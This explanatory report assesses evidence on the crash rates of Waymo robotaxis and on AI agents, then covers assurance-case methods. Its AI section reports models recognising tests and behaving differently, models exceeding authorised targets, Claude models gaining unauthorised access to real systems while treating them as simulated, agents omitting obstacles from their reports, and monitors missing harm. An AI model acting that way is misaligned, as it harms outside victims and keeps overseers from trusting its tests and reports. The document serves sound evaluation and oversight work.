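Most of what anyone knows about the crash rates of driverless cars in America comes from Waymo, the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo's newest release, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), covers 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

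| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| A pedestrian crash with injuries | 0.03 | 0.34 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo shows its intervals as bars on a chart. The intervals in the table come from a simple Poisson calculation on the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, and they treat the human rates as exact. The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

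The human rates come from police records and traffic counts in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. It has published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. At least five of its six authors work for Waymo.

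Readers may doubt Waymo's analysis because the company is assessing its own safety. Waymo replies that it takes its crash data from reports it must file under federal law, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger have since done a similar analysis in *Rise of the machines* (2026). They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from all companies between 2021 and 2024. After they removed duplicates, crashes off public roads, cars under manual control and events that weren't crashes, 736 remained. They then read each description and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police.

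Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction is 68%, and the same simple calculation gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction for injury crashes alone, very close to Waymo's own figure. The IIHS team had to take the mileage from Waymo, so an error there would affect both studies.

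Insurance claims are a third source of evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This makes it less likely that Waymo looks good only because it is being compared with old cars that lack automatic braking.

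Together, these studies make a strong case that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where they operate, though the size of the difference is less certain.

### What can distort the comparison

*Location* matters more than people tend to expect. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a fleet in San Francisco whose early test areas were safer than the county average. When the fleet began commercial service, it spent more time in dense districts where human drivers crash more, and the appropriate human crash rate for comparison rose to over 30% above the county's. Location may partly explain why IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, but IIHS also used a rate for the whole urban area without adjusting for where in it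 Waymo drove.

Neither study could match the time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages. Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are generally higher late at night.

*Unreported crashes* make human drivers look safer than they are. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes in the United States are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury rate. Without the correction, the rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to about 74%. IIHS instead discards robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, which requires a lot of judgement. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a written version of the same test and kept 26.8% of the crashes, while the IIHS researchers kept 21.6%. If that difference applied equally to Waymo's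 driverless crashes, the 68% reduction would become about 61%. The corrections change the size of the result but do not reverse it.

Companies and police forces also *define a crash differently*. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo had to report, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Few people would call the police about such a collision. Towing can also be a misleading measure of severity. Jang counted 791 crashes in which a tow truck took away only the automated vehicle and 159 in which one took away the other party's. A fleet operator may tow a car because of a broken sensor, even if a person could have driven it home.

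A simpler mistake is to divide the number of crashes in the city, rather than the number of vehicles involved in them, by the distance driven. Suppose the city's police recorded 1,000 injury crashes last year, involving 1,800 vehicles, and all the vehicles in the city drove a total of a billion kilometres. The city had one crash per million km, but an average vehicle was in 1.8 crashes per million km. The vans' rate should be compared with the second figure, because the operator counts every crash that involves one of its vans but only the kilometres its own vans drove. Using the first would make the vans look almost twice as bad as they are.

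*Empty vehicles* make crashes look milder. About 52% of the driverless crashes that Jang examined happened with no passengers on board. Among driverless crashes severe enough to compare with police records, 28% injured someone, against 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, 44% of the crashes injured someone, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo reasonably replies that its injury rate includes people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in airbag crashes is the same as its reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars probably don't explain much of the reduction in injury crashes. The vans never carry passengers, which benefits the city but makes a low injury rate weaker evidence that they drive well.

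In the federal reports, the companies that operate automated vehicles write the descriptions of their own crashes. Other fields in the reports, which record where the vehicles touched, show 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle hit the other one. Jang's language model identified only 7 of these from the companies' descriptions, even though its instructions were to consider only the point of contact. People might have done better, but anyone who classifies crashes from a company's description should check it against the other data. Researchers also need to check how each company records driverless cars. Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator, whereas Waymo recorded no operator, so a researcher who selects "none" gets Waymo's crashes and almost nobody else's.

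Waymo pools data from all its software versions. It argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, that recent miles dominate the total, and that studies of features such as automatic braking routinely combine products from several manufacturers. The second point is true, as more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. The pooled rate is a reasonable measure of how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but it is poor evidence of whether the current version is safe. If the newest release had covered 10 million miles with twice the usual injury rate, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.69.

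Finally, *people may have prevented crashes* that the software would have had. A log of driving with safety drivers records the combined performance of the software and the drivers. For the vans, the operator should list every time a safety driver took over, then replay each case in the simulator, within its qualified limits, to see what would have happened without the takeover. If two replays end in an injury, that would be a reason to use the third row of the distance table even if nobody was actually hurt. Waymo's published miles exclude driving with a person behind the wheel, but its cars can ask remote staff for information. The company says that an outside audit found this consistent with industry practice. The audit doesn't show how often the answers prevented a crash, and a company that later assigned more cars to each employee could not assume that its old crash rate would continue.

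### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) includes many of these precautions in its fifteen recommendations for studies that compare the past crash rates of automated vehicles with a benchmark. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The right-hand column applies each recommendation to the vans.

| Recommendation | What it would mean for the vans |
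|---|---|
| 1. Make the two sets of data compatible | Count crashes, vehicles and daytime kilometres in the same way for vans and people |
| 2. Aim for accuracy, then err on the cautious side | Repeat the calculation without the correction for unreported crashes |
| 3. Prefer outcomes that are directly measurable | Use injuries and airbags before estimates of damage |
| 4. Consider transforming the data where those fall short | Estimate the risk of injury from the force of each impact |
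| 5. Quantify the uncertainty | Give an interval with every rate |
| 6. Cite all data sources | Name the police database and the years it covers |
| 7. Describe the make-up of both sets of data | Show how much of the driving took place on each type of street |
| 8. Describe the deployment | List the software versions, vans, streets and remote staff |
| 9. Document each step | Allow an outsider to repeat the calculation |
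| 10. State the limitations | Say in which direction each one probably shifts the result |
| 11. Build on earlier work and justify the scope | Explain why any type of crash is missing |
| 12. Ask a specific question | Ask about injury crashes per kilometre instead of "safety" |
| 13. Keep the conclusions within the design | Make no claims about driving at night |
| 14. Be careful across levels of severity | Don't predict deaths from scraped bumpers |
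| 15. Give crashes per distance | Write "0.5 crashes per million km" |

Distances between crashes are easy to misread. If a fleet improves from 1 million to 2 million km per crash, it has five fewer crashes in every 10 million km. Improving from 2 million to 3 million km per crash looks like an equal gain, but it prevents fewer than two crashes in every 10 million km.

The fourteenth recommendation matters most for public debate. Scanlon and colleagues warn that serious crashes have a different mix of causes from minor ones, so deaths may not fall by the same percentage as minor crashes. People are tempted to assume they will, because minor crashes are common enough to produce a clear result quickly. But a fleet might be very good at avoiding slow collisions in traffic and no better than people at noticing a motorcyclist speeding at night.

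The checklist's authors include staff from Waymo, Cruise, insurers and universities, and two of the three IIHS researchers who later studied Waymo. This breadth gives the checklist some authority, but it also means that the companies being examined helped to write the rules, and Waymo itself assessed whether its 2025 study complied. The checklist also can't supply data that nobody collects, such as how far sober, attentive drivers travel. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses the checklist to argue more broadly that dividing crashes by miles corrects one weakness of raw counts, but the comparison is still only as good as the match between the two groups' roads and conditions.

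### Other cities and other companies

Percentage reductions don't transfer from one city to another. Waymo's injury rate is higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix (0.67 against 0.56 per million miles), but its reduction relative to human drivers is also larger there (90% against 71%), because human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile. An authority elsewhere should look at the rates themselves. Waymo's have stayed between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas, which is some reason to expect similar performance in a sixth city like them. But none of the five gets appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

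Small samples can also produce impressive percentages. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than them would still have had none about 15% of the time. The IIHS figure for Austin, 4% more crashes than human drivers, is equally weak evidence of a higher crash rate.

Waymo's record is not evidence of how well any other company's vehicles drive. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, another robotaxi company, but neither company published the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not the distance driven. Jang avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crash instead of their frequency, and finds that single-vehicle crashes make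 up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers'. This kind of comparison can reveal a weakness in how a fleet drives, but not whether the fleet crashes too often.

*Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a launch and states that no single metric is enough. Waymo uses crash data afterwards to check whether its predictions were right, not to justify the launch.

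The operator of the vans might still cite Waymo to argue that the authority's limit is achievable. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is one per 2.4 million km, slightly better than the limit of one per 2 million. Its Los Angeles rate, one per 1.9 million km, would miss the limit. But a fleet with a crash rate so close to the limit must drive far more than 6.0 million km to show that it meets the limit. If the vans were exactly as good as Waymo's cars, they would have about an 8% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. For an even chance of meeting the 95% standard, they would have to drive about 200 million km, which would take the 50 vans 73 years.

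## Judging evidence about AI agents that may behave differently under test

The operator could not drive the vans far enough to prove their crash rate. A software agent can work through hundreds of test tasks overnight, so the amount of evidence is less of a problem, but the agent may behave differently in a test than in real work.

Suppose the operator also wants an AI agent in its dispatch office. The agent is a general-purpose language model connected to the booking system. It would handle about 200 customer requests a day by rebooking deliveries, changing the vans' routes and paying small refunds. Dispatching lies inside the system boundary the authority drew earlier, so the authority has good reason to care about the agent. If the agent promised a customer an evening delivery, it could send a van out after sunset, which the authority never approved.

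### An open-ended role

A van encounters many kinds of streets but its only task is driving, whereas customers can ask the agent for anything. One may want a parcel moved to Thursday, and another may want it left with a neighbour whose house number she has forgotten. If the agent is told to "sort out delivery problems", it has to decide what that includes, and a general-purpose model can attempt almost anything its tools allow. The definition of the agent's role therefore has to list what it may not do as well as its tasks.

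The agent's configuration includes the model version, the instructions, the tools, any memory of earlier conversations, the safeguards and the permissions. An agent that drafts refunds for staff to approve is a different system from one that issues refunds itself, even if both use the same model.

The operator needs to support two separate claims. The first is that the agent resolves requests about as well as the dispatch staff do. The second is that it stays within its permissions and reports honestly what it did. Evidence for the first claim is easier to find but provides very little support for the second.

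### Evidence that an agent can do a job

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the most realistic tests of ability. It uses 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers, including animations, architectural designs and data analyses. Each project has a brief, input files and a professional's finished version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours. The researchers kept 230 of the projects private so that nobody could train a model on them.

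An agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work. Three people then independently compare its version with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that by November 2026 that model had reached 41.3%, or 99 projects. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%. An authority relying on the previous year's score would have badly underestimated what agents could do.

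The score is also specific to the configuration tested. Fable 5.2 achieved its result at a "high effort" setting. In the original study, GPT-5 scored 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer screen. Those scores represent only four projects and two projects, so chance could explain the difference. The operator should still ask for results from the set-up it plans to use.

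### What a success rate leaves out

Even a perfect score would not have settled the dispatch question. The dispatch agent would mostly deal with customers, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves dealing with a client or a team because each project had to be self-contained.

The score also treats all failures alike. If one agent returns an empty file and another overwrites the client's only copy of the original, both have failed the project. A completion rate also mixes safe successes with those an agent achieved through unsafe behaviour, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, observes. The dispatch agent, for example, could satisfy every customer by giving refunds to people who weren't entitled to them.

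At 41.3%, more than half of the deliverables are still unacceptable, and someone has to spend time working out which. The index's evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes per judgement on average, but they had a professional's finished version to compare against, and an employer who already had that wouldn't need the agent.

The authority can use a success rate to rule out a plainly incapable agent. To approve an agent, it needs to know what the agent does when it fails and what steps it takes when it succeeds.

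### How reviewers weighed DeepMind's evidence

Evidence about conduct is harder to judge, as an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model could do such harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind tested for both abilities and concluded that the model fell short.

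*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that safety case that took about four person-months. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They checked in turn whether the tests measure the ability the claim is about (*proxy validity*), whether the model really had done poorly on the tests, and whether a poor test result would hold in deployment (*transfer*).

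| What the results are supposed to show | Support from stealth tests | Support from awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on them | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The support is weakest in the bottom row, which matters most for a deployment decision. One reason is that DeepMind's eleven tests were weak proxies for situational awareness. Nine of them depended on whether the model noticed that a configuration setting was blocking its task, so Barrett and colleagues counted only about three distinct tests. A model that was aware of its situation could also fail because it gave up too early or used its tools clumsily.

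There was a different reason to doubt that the results would transfer to real use. Most of the tests ran in a single session and examined the model more or less by itself. In real use, the surrounding software might supply memory, documents and permissions, which could give the model some of the awareness it had failed to show in the tests. For example, its instructions might state where it is running, so it wouldn't have to work that out.

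The reviewers chose not to publish numerical scores. They could have expressed each judgement as a likelihood ratio (explained in the next section), but the inputs would have been highly subjective and many of the tests overlapped. The main disagreements were about what the tests measured, and no formula for adding up results could resolve those. The two people who did the weighing called the outputs "not directly useful", but found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles.

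One stealth test required the model to carry out a long plan. An assessor who has to ask how likely a stealthy model would be to fail soon realises that one with poor planning skills would fail. Recording only "failed" would miss this, and a final score would mostly hide the reasoning. This is the experience of two people on one safety case, but it fits a dispute about what test results mean.

Barrett and colleagues went further and argued that tests of a model's outward behaviour can never be enough when the possible harm is severe. Safety engineers typically want such systems to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the arithmetic used for the vans, showing this would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. That standard is demanding and probably wrong for an office agent, but the authority should consider it if anyone proposes letting the agent control something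 that could do more harm than refunds.

In fairness to DeepMind, it had acknowledged many of these weaknesses, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's bias.

### When an agent recognises a test

An AI agent reads its surroundings, which may show that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently than it would in operation. Car brakes don't have this problem, since they work the same way whether the car carries a person or a crash-test dummy.

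Developers now check whether models reason about how they will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which a model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before acting, includes reasoning about how someone will grade or reward it. The measure counts only what the model writes down, so a low count could mean that the model rarely thinks about grading or that it rarely mentions it.

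The problem got worse in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to highlights from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and scored about the same on most tests of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, takes the similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

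That may be too strong. A model that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would have anyway, just as an honest cashier gives correct change whether or not the manager is watching. But the unchanged score is now harder to interpret, because it could be the same whether the two models behave equally well in use or the newer one behaves worse and recognises more of the tests.

The same doubt applies to very good results. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a clarification that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". An authority that had recorded the 0% as proof that the model stays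 within its permissions would have had to correct its record.

### When the testers are wrong about the test

Testers can also be mistaken about their own set-up. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and the systems they reached were real.

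The mistake undermined the tests because the recorded actions that appeared to be simulated were real and had real victims. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, so customers use a different configuration from the one tested. One outside company had built all four exercises, and the same faulty assumption affected them all.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. In the most serious case, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue.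 It also concluded that its own claims about what the model believed, which it had based on what the model said, were too strong.

A model's explanation of its own behaviour is therefore an evidence item like any other, and it needs screening before anyone relies on it.

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned of behaviour this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It has since built simulated versions, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But in every harmful run, the model had correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The program running the tests is also designed to provoke bad behaviour. The percentages are useful for comparing models, with some caution, but they do not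 estimate how often such actions would occur in real use.

In these replicas, the models behaved worse when they thought nothing was real, whereas people usually worry that an agent will behave better when it recognises a test. Test scores can therefore be too high or too low, so the authority can't correct them by marking every score down a little.

### What 300 clean tests establish

The operator gives the dispatch agent 300 test requests, including angry customers, impossible deadlines and people asking for deliveries after dark. In none of them does the agent exceed its permissions. If the tests are independent and typical of real requests, the authority can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%:

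3.00 ÷ 300 = 1%

Now suppose that the agent acts differently in 5% of real cases because something about them tells it that they are not tests. The 300 results contain no information about those cases, so in the worst case it fails in all of them. The 1% limit still applies to the other 95%:

(0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 100%) = 5.95%, or about 6%

At 200 requests a day, the limit rises from two failures a day to twelve. The true figure may be far lower. If the agent failed in only half of the unusual cases, the limit would be about 3.5%, but the tests don't support that assumption.

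More tests of the same kind barely help, so the operator needs a different kind of evidence. With 3,000 clean results, the first term falls to about 0.1%, but the total is still 5.1%. The 5% is also an assumption, and the tests can't confirm it because they only record how the agent behaves when tested.

### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make tests resemble real work. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. The dispatch operator could do something similar with last month's customer messages, after removing the names.

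Replaying old messages works well for the first reply. After that, if the agent answers differently from the employee who handled the case, the customer's recorded response no longer fits, and someone has to invent a new one. Invented messages can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Anthropic suspects this happened in some of its replicas, where a language model wrote the "human" messages, and it describes representative tests of this kind as an open research problem.

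The operator can also check for the problem directly by running each request twice, once with a note that this is a training exercise and once without. If the agent offers a refund in one version and refuses it in the other, the original 300 results are doubtful evidence of how it behaves in real use. If the two versions match, the authority has learned only that this particular note makes no difference.

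### Permissions in stages

An operator that can't rule out bad behaviour can limit the harm such behaviour would cause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages for its models: research in isolated environments, closely monitored use inside the company, and release to outside users. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation that could block the model even from internal use.

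The dispatch agent could start by drafting replies for staff to send. Next, it might rebook deliveries by itself, but only between sunrise and sunset, a limit the booking system would enforce whatever the agent requested. Finally, it could issue refunds, with a cap on each payment and on the daily total. Under these limits, even a 6% failure rate would cost money and cause inconvenience but would not create a danger on the road.

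Each stage is weaker evidence about the next than it seems. An agent that cannot pay refunds cannot misuse them, so a month of drafting without problems shows little about how it would handle money. The first stage also depends on staff reading the drafts properly. Barrett and colleagues list fatigue, time pressure and excessive trust in automation among the predictable ways human oversight fails, and someone who has approved 500 good drafts in a row may not read the next one closely.

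### Evidence from inside the model

This evidence would be much easier to judge if researchers could see directly whether a model had recognised a test. Anthropic tried to do this for its incidents by analysing the models' internal activity. The results, which Anthropic rightly described with caution, "weakly suggested" that what Claude Mythos 5 wrote was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or conveyed more confidence than that state showed.

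Such evidence can give the authority a reason to distrust a clean result, but it can't yet replace one. An operator that buys access to someone else's model may be unable to obtain this evidence itself and would have to ask the developer for it.

### Monitored trial use

Real requests provide the most direct evidence. If staff checked 300 of them, chosen at random over several weeks, and found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would again be about 1%, without any assumption about how tests compare with real use. Mistakes could affect real customers, so the trial should begin with the narrowest permissions. The agent might also recognise that it is being observed, which is a reason to monitor it permanently and not to announce which requests staff will check.

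The calculation assumes that the checkers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 300 clean checks give a limit of about 2%. How many they notice depends heavily on what they look at. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so staff who read only the agent's summaries would miss some of what went wrong. They should compare the summaries with the booking and payment records.

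Automatic monitors have a similar weakness. Anthropic tested one on the record of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. In another of the incidents, however, the monitor would probably have missed the harm without the reasoning. The operator should therefore run the check twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without it, and have a person review any request that either check flags.

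## Combining evidence and finding what is missing

The operator's file now contains items that the authority has qualified for stated uses. The test house has repeated the braking runs with version 4.3 of the software, and the longest stop took 23.6 metres, inside the 25-metre limit. The operator has also measured its simulator's margin, run the tests missing from its list of situations, and submitted the record of a pilot in another city, where the vans drove 1.2 million km without an injury crash. None of these items alone establishes that the vans have at most one injury crash per 2 million km, and neither does collecting them in one file.

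One reason is that parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. Suppose the operator had tested the pedestrian detector and the brakes separately. The detector passes if it recognises a person within one second, and the brakes pass if they stop the van within 17 metres of the command. At 50 km/h the van covers almost 14 metres in that second, so it could need about 31 metres to stop, which exceeds the 25-metre limit. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, one of the recurrent problems in robotics is that engineers verify each part, but the parts rely on incompatible assumptions.

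### From the braking report to the crash rate

To use the braking report, the authority has to infer a crash rate in a city from 120 runs on a track. Each row of the table is a step in that inference and relies on the row above it.

| What the authority wants to conclude | What it has to assume |
|---|---|
| In these 120 runs, the van stopped within 25 metres | The speed sensor and the scoring script were right |
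| On a wet city street, a van at 50 km/h stops within 25 metres of an adult coming into view | The software detects people as early as it detects the dummy, and the streets grip like the track |
| A van does not hit an adult who steps out from between parked vehicles | The van slows wherever parked vehicles hide the kerb, and nobody steps out closer than it can stop |
| The vans handle all their hazards well enough | The hazard list is complete, and the evidence on the other hazards is as good |
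| The vans have at most one injury crash per 2 million km | The operator knows how often each hazard arises and how often the vans fail |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful". Here, the result of the 120 runs is something measured, and the claim about wet city streets is something useful. People tend to infer the useful claim from the test report without noticing that they have taken a step. Bloomfield and Rushby give each step a *side-claim*, stating the conditions under which the step is valid. The right-hand column contains the side-claims for the vans.

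Small doubts add up along a chain like this. If the authority were 95% sure of each of the five steps, and the doubts were independent, it could be only 77% sure of the conclusion. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a more extreme case from an argument that a company would take a dangerous AI function offline within a week. Assessors were 48% confident that the company would detect a new kind of attack, 81% confident that it would revise its safety case, and 56% confident that it would then remove the system, which leaves about 22% confidence in the whole argument.

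Different kinds of evidence can also strengthen each other. Airliners are allowed a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flying hours, and testing one aircraft for that long would take about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, without other information, a system that has run for some number of hours without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one. If engineers already have good reason to be 95% confident that the software contains no critical faults, they can expect roughly ten times as many failure-free hours. Strong design evidence would strengthen the vans' driving record in the same way. But such prior confidence is hard to justify for learned software, and the calculation was meant for conventional systems.

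### Looking for reasons the claim could be false

Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing and checking arguments of this kind. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced it, reports that ordinary safety cases were "floundering" on autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Its inputs are claims, evidence, reasoning steps and side-claims. Every step has to be deductive, meaning that its conclusion must be true if everything below it is true. If the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, the writers have to find what is missing.

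Reviewers then look for defeaters, which can apply to any part of the argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model arguments for autonomous systems, distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a safety driver's note that a van failed to brake for a man stepping out from behind a lorry. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the fact that a dummy used in testing reflects radar better than people do.

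Until someone investigates a defeater, the part of the argument it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that part, up to the top-level claim. Good results elsewhere can't make up for the missing support. The method therefore shows which parts of the argument are settled and which are still open, and it lists the doubts that people have decided to accept.

Nobody can remove every doubt. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, people may stop investigating only when they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. They treat doubts as minor if each is harmless alone but many together might matter. For example, ten undecided warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, but a hundred might not.

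The method's main weakness is that it relies on people to decide whether each doubt has a good enough answer, and the map omits any doubt that nobody raised. The method also has no built-in pass mark. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds to suit the system and the risk.

*Eliminative induction* begins with the ways a claim could be false, and confidence in the claim grows as people rule them out. Some versions report a count, such as eight out of ten doubts eliminated. The count is easy to misread because it falls to eight out of twelve if reviewers think of two more doubts, even though the vans are no worse. It also gives a smudged lens the same weight as a failed brake.

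Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, mark each claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a score. If the justification for a step isn't true, the conclusion is uncertain however good the evidence below it. In their example, software finds cracks in photographs about as often as experts do from the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person, so the claim that the software matches a real inspection stays uncertain. Under this strict rule, a large safety case could easily remain uncertain for years. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should rely on an argument with unresolved uncertainties. They have not yet validated the method on real cases.

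### What a second piece of evidence adds

Suppose a track test passes 95% of the time if a claim about the vans is true, but also passes 40% of the time if the claim is false, perhaps because the dummy rarely appears in awkward places. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable the result is if the claim is true:

0.95 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 2.4

An authority that began at 50% confidence would be about 70% confident after one pass, which has a likelihood ratio of 2.375. If three passes are independent, their ratios multiply to 2.375³, or about 13.4, and raise its confidence to 93%. Three copies of the same evidence still have a combined ratio of 2.375. If the operator's test report, comparison with the old software and risk calculation all use the same week of runs, an authority that multiplies their ratios will reach 93% when it should have stayed at 70%.

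Independence is hard to achieve. Tests are independent if, when the claim is false, a misleading pass on one doesn't make a misleading pass on another more likely. Three separate test sessions aren't independent if the dummy appears in the same easy places each time. Most real evidence lies somewhere between three copies of one result and three independent tests.

In this example, a failure is 12 times as likely if the claim is false (60%) as if it is true (5%). One failure almost cancels three independent passes, so a missing failed run matters a lot.

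Dependence causes the same trouble with safeguards. Suppose the main driving software and a separate emergency brake each fail to respond to a certain hazard 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time:

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

Now suppose that 30% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply. The shared cause accounts for 3%, and the remaining 7% of failures can still coincide by chance:

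3% + (7% × 7%) ≈ 3.5%

A third safeguard with the same power supply would hardly help, because the shared 3% would remain. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also lists software, communication and calibration as things that backup parts may share. The operator of the vans should work out what single event could disable both safeguards and test that event directly.

### Three ways to calculate confidence

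Several methods try to turn a whole argument into numbers.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | A diagram of what depends on what, with probabilities for each combination | The probability that a claim is true, and how each result changes it |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | Support for a claim, support against it, and support that fits either | A lower figure (belief) and an upper figure (plausibility) |
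| Subjective logic | Counts of good and bad results, or expert opinions | Belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one |

A *Bayesian network* has the advantage that it can represent dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby use one to show that passing its tests raises the probability that a program is correct from 98.5%, which their starting figures already implied, to 99.5%. An incorrect program would pass 33% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3. The ratio is low mainly because the *test oracle*, which decides whether each run passed, as the vans' scoring script does, is unreliable. When they add a check on whether the specification is suitable for testing, incorrect programs pass only 13% of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

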